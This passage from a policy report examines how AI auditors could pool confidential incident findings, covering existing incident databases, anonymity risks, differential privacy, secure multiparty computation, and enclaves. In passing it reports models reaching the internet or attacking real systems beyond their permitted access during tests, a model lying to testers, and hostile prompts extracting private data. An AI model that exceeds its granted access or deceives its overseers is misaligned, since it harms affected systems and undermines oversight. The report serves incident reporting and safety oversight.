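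The results would depend heavily on how the question was worded. If a custodian had asked on 29 July 2026 how many runs involved a model reaching the internet after its instructions said it had no access, Irregular would have found matches. The UK's AI Security Institute would have reported none, because it had deliberately switched internet access on. Both would have reported matches if the question had been about models acting on systems outside the exercise.

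Counting the runs would fill the biggest gap in the drug reports. The 12 and 30 reports of anomaly A in the earlier example could come from very different situations:

| | Runs with the component | Runs without it | Rate with it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Situation 2 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

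The PRR is 4.0 in both situations. In the first, the component has no connection with anomaly A. Systems that use it have fewer faults of other kinds, so anomaly A makes up a larger share of their reports. In the second, anomaly A is eight times as common in systems that use the component. An exchange that collected only anomalies could not tell the two situations apart, and might investigate one of the safer components in the pool.

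Auditors can also run controlled experiments, because they can repeat a test with the component and then with a substitute. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, with and without the drug. In the second situation, 10,000 runs of each kind should produce about 12 cases with the component and one or two with the substitute. Ten auditors could each do 1,000 runs of each kind, provided they all used the same test and the same version of the model.

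This method takes many more runs when the fault is rarer. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, about 1 in 23,500, a set of 10,000 runs would most likely contain no cases. Auditors could then restart the model from a point just before the fault appeared, as Anthropic did in its later study, but they would need a transcript of at least one case and continued access to the model. Some components are also hard to swap. An auditor can replace a test environment in an afternoon, but only the developer can retrain a model without a suspect set of training data.

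## Can an incident database stay anonymous with so few developers?

If only six developers contribute to an incident database, readers may need just three ordinary facts about a model to work out who made it, even if the database leaves out the developer's name. Statistical methods that protect people in large datasets work poorly for a group this small. A closed database could still give developers reasonable protection if a custodian knew their names and other auditors received only a few broad facts. None of the main AI databases works quite like that today.

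### What the existing databases hold

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public accounts of harm. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other published source. Editors link it to an incident, write a summary, and tag the system, its developer, its user and those harmed. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought its incident numbers up to 1618.

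The database can't hold confidential findings, because every incident needs a public source. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and found that only three, including this database's, let the reporter stay anonymous. This anonymity covers the person who submits an article but not the company the article is about.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a larger collection that software fills from the news. Language models sort news events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become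 a separate event. The monitor is also designed to merge similar events, but the companies' accounts of the Irregular affair came out over seven weeks, so it could easily have counted one faulty test environment as several incidents.

Both collections depend on what companies choose to make public. Google disclosed its three cases only when a newspaper asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

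The OECD is also developing a form that anyone could use to report an incident. It would use the 29 fields set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's role, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The developer's name and the model version are optional, and there is no field for the number of test runs. An auditors' exchange would need almost the opposite requirements, because its custodian couldn't remove duplicates without the model version and its readers would have little use for the submitter's email address.

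The closest thing to a confidential exchange is AI Incident Sharing, launched in the fall of 2024 by MITRE, the nonprofit that holds the airlines' pooled data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) compares it to the aviation system. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership. Members receive anonymized data about other organizations' incidents, an arrangement IT Brew (2024) describes as an exchange of reports for access. The form has 53 fields, 15 of them mandatory. Reporters can't submit it anonymously, so MITRE knows who sent each report, as a custodian should.

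MITRE's incident-sharing service covers incidents in systems already in operation, which may exclude most tests of unreleased models. Fifteen organizations, including Microsoft, several banks and FS-ISAC, worked with MITRE on the project, but none of the six companies in the White House accord did. There seems to be no public count of the reports the service has received.

| | Who submits | What it records | What it hides | Confidential audit findings |
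|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published source | Harm and near harm, with the companies' names | The submitter, on request | None |
| OECD monitor | Nobody yet; software collects news | Incidents and hazards in the news | Nothing about the companies that the news has reported | None |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Incidents in operational systems | The organizations involved | Possible, but the number is unknown |

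The AI Incident Database's founder had expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says this hasn't happened in eight years and mainly blames liability, since a company's written record of harm could help people who sue it. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a reporter send one report to many developers and databases at once. This would save auditors time when reporting flaws in public models, but the report names the affected model, so it doesn't hide the developer.

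### How few facts it takes to name a developer

The uncertainty about which of six equally likely developers a report concerns is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. One yes-or-no fact removes at most one bit on average. Two facts therefore can't identify all six developers, but three can. The developers in this example are invented:

| Developer | Publishes model weights | Released a model in May | Sells a robotics product |
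|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| F | No | No | No |

If an auditor reports that a model's weights are public and that its developer released nothing in May, the developer can only be C. If the developer did release a model in May, it could be A or B, but a mention of robotics would show which. All three facts are public, and an auditor might include any of them without thinking of it as identifying.

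Numbers can be even more revealing. Anyone who has read Anthropic's July post would recognize a search of 141,006 runs. The auditor's name can also identify the client if the auditor has announced who hired it.

### Why k-anonymity fails here

K-anonymity is a common safeguard for published data. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying facts appears in at least k records. With k = 3, each record matches at least two others on those facts.

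If the table above had one record per developer, it would have k = 1, because every row is different. Removing the robotics column would still leave C and F each in a group of one. To reach k = 3, the custodian would also have to remove the release column and publish only whether the weights were public. At k = 6, it couldn't publish any of the three facts.

Even then, the protection could fail in three ways. Four records about one developer's model could satisfy k = 4, so the custodian has to count developers instead of records. If all three developers in a group have the fault, a reader learns that each of them has it without matching records to developers. Readers in such a small industry also know a lot already. A developer that recognizes its own case in a group of three has only two candidates left for any other case, and only one if either of those two has disclosed its own case publicly.

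### Subtracting one total from another

The custodian could publish totals instead of records, but readers can compare totals published at different times. Suppose five developers take part in October and a sixth joins in November:

| | October | November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the pool | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Developers with the fault | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
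| Cases | 12 | 19 | 7 |

If the other five companies had nothing new to report, the difference between the two totals shows that the newcomer's model has the fault and that its auditor found seven cases in 20,000 runs. Both totals would still satisfy the old American condition that a statistic have at least five contributors.

Someone could also set this up deliberately. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers who know the rules for publishing totals could plant reports and use the totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if a total required five reports, an attacker could submit four and wait. When the total appeared, the attacker could subtract its own four reports to isolate the fifth. The custodian can prevent this particular attack by verifying every contributor and counting each developer only once.

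Some totals don't need subtracting. If the custodian announces that all six developers have a fault, it has named them all.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to each total. It limits how much any one participant's data can change the chance of a given result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one developer's data. A method M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

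Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the developer's data as with the other.

Suppose the custodian wants to publish how many of the six developers have a fault. One developer can change this count by at most 1, so the custodian can add noise from a Laplace distribution with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|). The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

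This protects individual developers. If a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular developer has the fault, the published count can raise that estimate to at most 73%. But this limit holds only if the other developers' results reveal nothing about this one. With recurring anomalies they often do, because these anomalies tend to have a common cause, so learning that most developers have a fault makes it more likely that the rest have it too.

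The protection also makes the count nearly useless. If the true number is two, the published figure will be closer to four than to two about 18% of the time. The noise exceeds 3 in either direction about 5% of the time, so a published figure of 3.0 would barely rule out zero or six. The same noise would hardly matter in a pool of 600 companies, where the difference between 200 and 400 affected companies would still be clear.

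Repeated publication makes this worse. If the custodian published the count every month with fresh noise and the true number stayed the same, readers could average twelve figures, reduce the standard deviation to about 0.4, and usually work out the exact number. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, the custodian would have to set it to 1/12 each month, giving the noise a standard deviation of about 17 on a count that can't exceed six.

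A count of cases needs more noise than a count of developers, because one developer can change it by more. If the custodian allowed up to 20 cases per developer, the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 28 cases. That would hide the rarest faults, which auditors most need to pool.

### What each remedy costs

The custodian could publish totals quarterly, which would mix more cases together, and admit newcomers in groups so that no total changed because of one company. But a finding made at a random time would then wait about 45 days on average to be published, whereas in July 2026 a warning had to arrive within about a day to prevent anything. With only six likely members, there may also be too few newcomers to form a group.

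Coarse categories cause less delay. The custodian could write "second quarter" instead of "May" and "fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs" instead of the exact rate. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making each category broad enough to contain enough reports, and note that rare combinations can identify a source. However, broad categories may lead auditors to match cases that have little in common.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors can prevent the custodian from publishing anything. Suppose it publishes a figure only if at least five of the six developers' auditors have reported that quarter, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. It would publish nothing in about a third of quarters.

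Tiered access would give everyone the type of anomaly and reserve the details for auditors who had signed a confidentiality agreement. This would preserve more useful information than the other restrictions, but each additional auditor who read the details could leak them. If ten auditors each had an independent 5% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

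The exchange could also make the six large developers harder to identify by admitting smaller ones. Adding 24 would raise the uncertainty about which developer a report concerns from 2.6 bits to 4.9. Companies that use the models could contribute too. Matias and Zhang argue for reporting along the whole chain from developer to user, because developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens to their models. Including more contributors would bring in more evidence, but it would add less anonymity than the increase in bits implies. If a model carried out a long attack on a company network without help, readers would immediately rule out most small developers. A bank's report about a chatbot may conceal the bank's identity but still make the model easy to guess.

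The most practical remedy is to let only the custodian see the names, which it needs anyway to remove duplicates. Everyone would have to trust the custodian, and one break-in or court order could expose the whole collection. For auditors, that risk is probably better than sending every finding to ten firms with the name removed.

### A minimal record for an auditor's report

The record below has enough detail for the custodian to match cases and for the other auditors to search their own logs. For an engagement with no anomalies, the auditor would fill in only the model, the tests, the dates and the number of runs.

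| Field | Does it help to match cases? | Could it expose the client? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Yes, by revealing duplicates | Yes, if its clients are known | Custodian |
| Developer, model and version | Yes | Yes, directly | Custodian |
| Base model and other known components | Yes | Often | Custodian |
| Supplier of the test environment | Yes | Yes, if it has few customers | Custodian |
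| Anomaly type, broad and narrow | Yes | Rarely at the broad level | Auditors see the broad type, and the narrow one if enough developers fit |
| Kind of test, and what the model was told it could do | Yes | Rarely | Auditors |
| Dates of the event and the report | Yes | Yes, especially near a release | Custodian; auditors see the quarter |
| Numbers of runs and cases | Yes | Yes, if exact | Custodian; auditors see a rough rate |
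| Severity: simulated, near miss or real harm | A little | Yes, if the harm reaches the news | Auditors |
| What the monitoring could not detect | Yes | Rarely | Auditors |
| How certain the auditor is | Yes | No | Auditors |
| What prompted the search, and whether the case is public | Yes | Often | Custodian |
| A test or log search that others can run | Yes | Only if it contains the client's material | Auditors |
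| Short description | Yes, for a new kind of anomaly | Often | Custodian |
| Who holds the transcript, and until when | No, but investigators need it | Yes | Custodian |

Another auditor might receive something like this: "In the second quarter of 2026, a model that had been told it had no internet access acted on a real system during a hacking exercise. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs and has been confirmed." The custodian would also see the model's name, the exact date and the supplier of the test environment.

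Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving flaw reports considered it critical to know whether a flaw was already public, but only two of the 12 forms had a field for this. In an auditors' exchange, that information would also help the custodian judge how much a new report would reveal.

The last field is there because transcripts may be deleted before anyone knows they matter. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a slow attack. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when logs kept for only six months could already have been deleted.

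Facts that are harmless on their own can identify a client when combined. Before releasing a record, the custodian should compare it with public information and count how many developers it could describe. If there are fewer than three, the custodian should send only the broad anomaly type. It should repeat the check whenever a developer makes an announcement, although it can't take back what it has already sent.

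### Agreeing on what to call an anomaly

None of this works unless auditors define their terms the same way, and existing definitions can put the same event in three different categories. Suppose a model starts to attack a real server during a test, and its own safeguard stops it. Under Atherton and McGregor's 2026 *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, this usually isn't even near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD could classify it as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents.

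*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that looking for trends across incidents requires a common taxonomy. Gekker and colleagues also call for shared terminology in AI security. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many of the terms, but auditors would still need categories for individual behaviors.

The existing lists cover only part of what auditors see. MITRE's ATLAS, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, catalogs what attackers do to AI systems. Like VERIS, it therefore suits attacks better than cases where a model misbehaves unprompted. The OECD's categories mostly cover who was harmed and how badly, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that neither the OECD monitor nor two other public collections has explicit fields for how an AI agent failed. Auditors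 should record which tools the model could use and which it used, as well as how much freedom it was meant to have and how much it had in practice.

Auditors could borrow the two levels of VERIS and start with perhaps ten broad types, plus an "other" category for anything new. Before joining, each firm could classify the same set of transcripts, so that the custodian could see where the firms disagreed and rewrite the definitions. The custodian would also have to date every revision, because otherwise a new category might look like a new fault.

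A more detailed taxonomy makes findings easier to match but weakens anonymity. Suppose auditors report 60 findings a year, and the taxonomy has ten broad types, four varieties of each and five kinds of test, for a total of 200 combinations. If the findings were spread at random, about 74% would be the only one with their combination. With just the ten broad types, almost none would be the only one of their type. The custodian can classify every finding at the finest level, but it should usually send the other auditors only the broad type.

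## Can auditors compare findings without revealing them?

Auditors can add up counts and match coded findings without showing them to one another or to a custodian. Comparing whole transcripts without revealing them is harder, and so far the only practical way is to run a language model inside protected hardware. None of these methods can verify that an auditor's input is true. In a group this small, the result can reveal whose finding it was, even if the inputs stay hidden.

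### Adding up counts in secret

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Its simplest form is additive secret sharing. Suppose auditors A, B and C have found 2, 0 and 3 cases of an anomaly and want to know only the total. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum, so 202 counts as 2.

Each auditor splits its count into three pieces. It picks two of them at random from 0 to 99, and chooses the last so that all three add up to its count. It then keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

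| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 41 | 77 | 84 | 202, so 2 |
| B's count | 15 | 60 | 25 | 100, so 0 |
| C's count | 90 | 8 | 5 | 103, so 3 |
| Column total | 46 | 45 | 14 | 105, so 5 |

Each auditor announces only its column total. The three totals add up to 105, so the auditors have found 5 cases between them.

A has received 15 from B and 90 from C. Both numbers are random and would be just as likely whatever B and C had found. But A can subtract its own 2 cases from the total and learn that B and C have 3 between them. In the same way, B learns that A and C have 5, and C learns that A and B have 2. Cryptography can't prevent this, because each auditor needs only its own count and the total they all asked for.

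If A and B collude, they can work out C's count by subtracting their own counts from the total. In a group of ten, nine would have to collude to work out the tenth's count. The participants can also send their pieces to separate organizations that do the calculation for them. Secrecy then depends on those organizations not colluding. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) describes this as a challenge for deployment, especially with many stakeholders.

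Additions like these require very little computation or data transfer. Ten auditors reporting on 40 types of anomaly would send one another 3,600 numbers, which is less data than a photograph. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, though, because with a modulus of 100, the auditors couldn't tell 105 cases from 5.

A simple sum would count a developer twice if two auditors had found the anomaly in the same model. To avoid this, each auditor could enter 1 for each developer where it found the anomaly and 0 for the others. If two auditors enter x and y for the same developer, the computation combines them as x + y − xy, which is 1 if either of them found it. Multiplying secret numbers takes extra rounds of messages, but it would let the auditors publish only whether at least three developers have the anomaly, which reveals less than a count.

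### Matching lists of codes

To add up cases, auditors have to know which anomaly to ask about. Two auditors can find the anomalies they have in common by using private set intersection, which shows them the items on both lists and keeps the others secret.

Hashing the lists instead would not keep the findings secret when there are few possible codes. A hash function turns a code into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, and the same code always gives the same string, so the auditors could compare strings instead of codes. But the earlier example taxonomy has only 200 combinations of anomaly type, variety and test. B could hash all 200 in a fraction of a second and look up every string that A had sent. Adding a secret password before hashing doesn't help, because B needs the password to make its own strings comparable.

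One common form of private set intersection gives each auditor a secret that the other never sees:

1. A and B turn each code on their lists into a number, using a public rule.
2. Each chooses a secret exponent and raises its own numbers to that power.
3. They exchange the results.
4. Each raises the numbers it has received to its own exponent, and B sends A's numbers back in the same order.
5. A looks for numbers that appear on both lists.

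This works because the order of the exponents makes no difference: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. In a small example, A's exponent is 3, B's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

| | Public number | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's code 17 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A's code 42 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| B's code 42 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B's code 58 | 3 | 13 | 12 |

Only code 42 gives the same final number on both lists, so A learns that B has seen it too, and can tell B. Anyone could guess exponents this small, but real systems use numbers too large to guess. A also learns how many codes B has, unless B adds dummy codes to its list.

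B can still cheat by putting all 200 codes on its list, which makes the intersection A's entire list. The auditors could limit the length of the lists, or have a third party certify each entry first.

The codes also have to match exactly. If one auditor files a case under "unauthorized interference" and another files a similar one under "covert sabotage", the method won't match them. Some versions tolerate misspellings and inconsistent formatting, but even these can't match records by meaning, as Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

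### Pay gaps and cyber losses

Employers in Boston have pooled their pay data in this way for about a decade. More than 50 of the city's biggest employers had promised to contribute to a study of the gender pay gap, but Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* reports that their lawyers and human resources staff then obstructed the effort.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* explains how the university's researchers got around this with a two-piece version of secret sharing. Each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all the companies and gives the university only the sums. The university subtracts these from the combined disguised totals to get the true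 combined totals.

The first report covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees (Boston Women's Workforce Council, *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*) and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). The 2021 report covered 134 companies. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a similar statewide platform.

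Some results are hard to interpret because the method shows researchers only totals. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reported a large fall in the gender pay gap. The researchers can't easily check whether employers changed what they paid or different employers took part, unless they build that comparison into the computation. AI auditors would have the same difficulty if the rate of a fault fell just after one of them left the pool.

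SCRAM, a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), handles information closer to audit findings. Seven large companies contributed encrypted data about their defenses and their losses from cyberattacks. A server used homomorphic encryption to calculate the totals without decrypting the data, and every company then had to use its own key to unlock the result.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that the data covered 50 incidents. Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. In one, attackers had communicated through network ports that should have been closed, although all seven companies said they blocked such ports. The pooled data suggested that this defense often fails, whereas a company with one such loss might have blamed its own staff.

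SCRAM's first version could only count and add, and people had to enter the data by hand on computers cut off from any network. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one company had formatted its data wrongly, which caused problems in the analysis. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that many of the companies MIT approached wanted to see the first results before contributing anything. The project later found more participants, and Weitzner's *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024) presents data from 84 municipalities.

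Requiring every auditor to help unlock the answer could delay it in an emergency. If each of ten auditors had an independent 90% chance of responding within a day, the chance that all ten would respond in that time would be only about 35%. The auditors could instead let any seven unlock the answer, which would raise the chance of unlocking it within a day to about 99%. But any seven who colluded could then unlock the others' findings too.

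### What financial auditors have tried

Research on auditors themselves is less advanced. *Distributed Ledgers and Secure Multi-Party Computation for Financial Reporting and Auditing* (Cao, Cong and Yang, 2024) proposes a way for rival accounting firms to check sales between their clients. If one firm's client claims to have sold $1 million of goods, the buyer's books should show a $1 million purchase. The seller's auditor posts an encrypted record, and the buyer's auditor confirms or disputes it, without either auditor showing the other its client's books. An earlier prototype by Cao, Cong and colleagues (2020) took 0.012 seconds per transaction, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

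Auditors may not join such a system because they gain little from it. In the paper's economic model, the first auditor to adopt the system can cut its fees and win clients, which leaves less for the second to gain. The first is likely to be the larger one, because it can spread the fixed costs over more clients. If both join, clients misreport less, but competition keeps the auditors' profits from rising. Clients who want to misreport can also choose trading partners outside the system. Developers could similarly hire AI auditors outside the exchange.

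Matching records is also easier for financial auditors. Both sides of a sale can record the same transaction number, but when two models develop the same fault, there is no shared number to record. AI auditors would first have to give both cases the same code. They could still match shared components exactly. If several auditors had been using Irregular's test environment, they could have matched its version number just as financial auditors match transaction numbers.

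Other researchers have looked at a single auditor with many clients. In *Federated and Privacy-Preserving Learning of Accounting Data in Financial Statement Audits*, Schreyer, Sattarov and Borth use federated learning. Each data holder trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes a version that detects irregular bookkeeping entries without the participants sharing a model either.

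An AI auditor could use federated learning to build a detector for strange transcripts while keeping each client's records separate. But the detector would need many examples, and at the rate in Anthropic's first search, 100,000 runs would contain only about four intrusions. It might do better by learning what ordinary runs look like and flagging runs that differ.

### False inputs and revealing answers

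Secrecy makes false inputs harder to catch. In the secret-sharing example, B could enter 97 instead of 0. Modulo 100 this works like −3, so it would cancel C's three cases and bring the total down to 2. The auditors could prevent this by requiring a cryptographic proof that every input lies between, say, 0 and 20. But no proof can show that an auditor who enters 0 has looked properly or formatted its data correctly. A custodian could notice an odd figure and ask the auditor about it, while participants in a secret computation see only the total.

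The auditors could reduce the problem by committing to their inputs. Each would publish an encrypted copy of its figures before the computation, and an inspector could later open a few of them and check them against the auditor's records. Clients would have to let the inspector see those records.

Even when every input is honest, the result can reveal too much. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed that SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies even though the encryption worked as intended. The same can happen with auditors. Suppose A, B and C publish that they found 5 cases in total and that only two of them found any. A, which found 2, now knows that one other auditor found the remaining 3. If A has also heard that C recently tested a model that had problems, it can guess that C found them.

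With only two auditors, the total reveals each one's figure to the other. If Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute had computed a total at the end of July 2026, each could have subtracted its own figure to get the other's.

Magrefty tested existing privacy techniques, including differential privacy, on small datasets and found them inadequate. The thesis proposes two alternatives: turning numbers into yes-or-no questions that participants sometimes answer at random, and grouping similar values before reporting them. Both lose some detail. Auditors also have to agree in advance which questions to allow, because participants could still subtract one total from another to infer private information.

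### Comparing transcripts inside protected hardware

Counting and matching work only after someone has reduced each transcript to a code. Judging whether two long transcripts show the same fault requires reading both. A language model could do this, but running one under encryption is extremely slow. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model. A one-word answer might be worth that wait, but a hacking transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and the time needed rises with the length of the input.

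Secure hardware is much faster. An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, using a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Before uploading anything, each auditor checks that this fingerprint matches the program they all agreed on. The program compares the transcripts, releases the answer and shuts down.

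Auditors can limit what the model reveals by restricting its answers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests fixing the model, the prompt and the permitted outputs in advance. For auditors, the outputs could be "same fault", "different fault" and "unsure". Each answer would then carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. But an auditor could learn a little more each time by uploading one invented transcript after another, so the number of questions must also be limited. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this approach's privacy guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on how well the model behaves.

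Duddu and He built a system of this kind and tried to make it leak. In one test, several parties each contributed short encyclopedia entries, and the model had to name the categories that all of their lists shared. Without extra defenses, hostile prompts made the three models tested reveal private entries in 49% to 100% of their answers. Further training, plus a second model that checked and rewrote the answers, reduced this to between 2% and 4%. The defended models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on naming the correct categories, where 1 is a perfect match.

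Those scores are modest for a task that is probably much easier than diagnosing a fault. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so a stronger model might do considerably better. A transcript from a hacking exercise could also contain text that misleads the model, whether or not the auditor put it there.

Even a fairly accurate model would produce many false matches if it compared every auditor's transcripts with every other auditor's. Suppose ten auditors each hold 50 anomalous transcripts. That makes 112,500 pairs from different auditors, and a model that wrongly matched 1% of them would produce more than 1,000 false matches. At 11 seconds per comparison, about what Duddu and He measured for a question about a short document, one machine would need about two weeks. If the auditors compared only transcripts with the same broad anomaly type, and there were ten equally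 common types, the machine would need about a day and a half and produce roughly 110 false matches. In an emergency, an auditor could compare one new transcript with the other auditors' 450 in under an hour and a half.

The hardware is already good enough for some audits. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a small Llama model in an enclave that had no graphics processor. The tests cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Running without a graphics processor made the tests about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost again. Newer enclaves include a graphics processor.

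*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google used such an enclave. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Google could not see the prompts, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead of under 5% and found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code were the main bottleneck.

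The pilot protected a test and a model from each other, but it didn't compare findings from different auditors. AVERI also relied on Google's proprietary code, which it could not check, and on Google's own service to verify the chip's signature. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the setup.

Auditors comparing findings about several developers would need to be more careful about whose equipment they used. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and Nvidia made the graphics processor, and both companies are due to hire auditors under the White House accord. Shumailov and colleagues warned in January 2025 that this type of processor, the H100, did not keep data in its own memory confidential, which ordinary processors can do. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for instance by measuring how long an operation takes, and Duddu and He did not test attacks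 on the hardware. An enclave is probably safe enough for de-identified findings, but a developer might reasonably refuse to let an auditor upload transcripts of an unreleased model to a rival's cloud.

### Does secrecy remove the legal risk?

These methods reduce exposure more than they reduce legal risk. No court seems to have ruled on whether an auditor discloses a client's information by entering it into a secret computation. An auditor that sends out only random-looking pieces can argue that nobody received the information. But computing a total for other auditors' benefit still uses the information, which a confidentiality agreement may forbid. Accountants bound by the AICPA's code would still need specific consent.

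The methods help more with trade secrets. A developer that insists on these methods has good evidence that it took reasonable steps to keep its findings secret, and the other auditors never receive the details.

Encrypted computations do little to resolve concerns about competition law or inside information, because the result is just as sensitive when the inputs stay hidden. For example, auditors who may not share their fees with each other shouldn't use an encrypted computation to find the average fee.

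A secret computation also creates no central collection of records for a court to demand, although a court could still order each auditor to hand over its own. In Boston, this kind of protection was enough to bring in employers whose lawyers had resisted ordinary data sharing. AI developers' lawyers might be persuaded too, but auditors would still have to negotiate a contract clause with them that allows the computation.

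### When a custodian is enough

A trusted custodian can do most of this work more simply, and can also do things that the cryptographic methods can't:

| | Custodian | Secret sharing or set intersection | Model in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the raw findings | The custodian's staff, and anyone who breaks in | Nobody, unless enough participants collude | Nobody, unless the hardware or software fails |
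| Can it compare free text? | Yes | No | Yes, with errors |
| Can it query a doubtful report? | Yes | No | Only if the agreed program allows it |
| Can it notice a new kind of anomaly? | Yes | No, because nobody has a code for it | Possibly, if someone asks the right question |

Noticing something new matters most in the first days of an incident. In late July 2026, auditors had no agreed code for a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise and attacks it. A person comparing two descriptions could have seen the resemblance, but a program matching codes would have found nothing. The simpler arrangement is usually enough for a few auditors who can agree on a custodian.

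Cryptography is worth the trouble when no single organization is acceptable to everyone, or when a leak of the findings would be too damaging. Auditors could then divide the custodian's job between two organizations, as Boston did. Each would hold one piece of every count, so a thief who broke into only one would get random numbers. If each had an independent 2% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of break-ins at both that year would be 0.04%. In practice the risks would not be fully independent, especially if both organizations used the same software.

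Secret matching could also help two auditors decide whether to talk. Government institutes in different countries, for example, may be unable to send their findings to each other or to a private custodian. If their contracts allowed them to match anomaly codes, they could learn from a single match that both had seen the same anomaly. Each could then ask its own developer for permission to discuss that one anomaly, which is a much easier request than one to share everything in case something matches.

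## Which legal protections exist, and what would new ones have to cover?

American law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, hospitals that pool reports of medical errors, and airlines that hand over safety data. AI auditors could rely on these laws for only some of their findings. The most relevant one, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, would cover a weakness that lets an attacker steal data, but probably not a model that lies to its testers. The Act also leaves an auditor's contract with its client in force, so adding AI to the Act's list of threats would not be enough.

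### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks or weaknesses that attackers could use, and "defensive measures", which detect or prevent attacks. Companies may share them only for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The table summarizes the protections in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) chapter.

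| Protection | What it does | Limit that matters to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to share | Lets companies share with one another and with the government, despite any other law | Contracts still apply |
| Protection from lawsuits | Tells courts to dismiss claims over sharing that follows the Act | Electronic reports to the federal government generally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security |
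| Antitrust exemption | Lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another investigate threats | Excludes boycotts, prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans |
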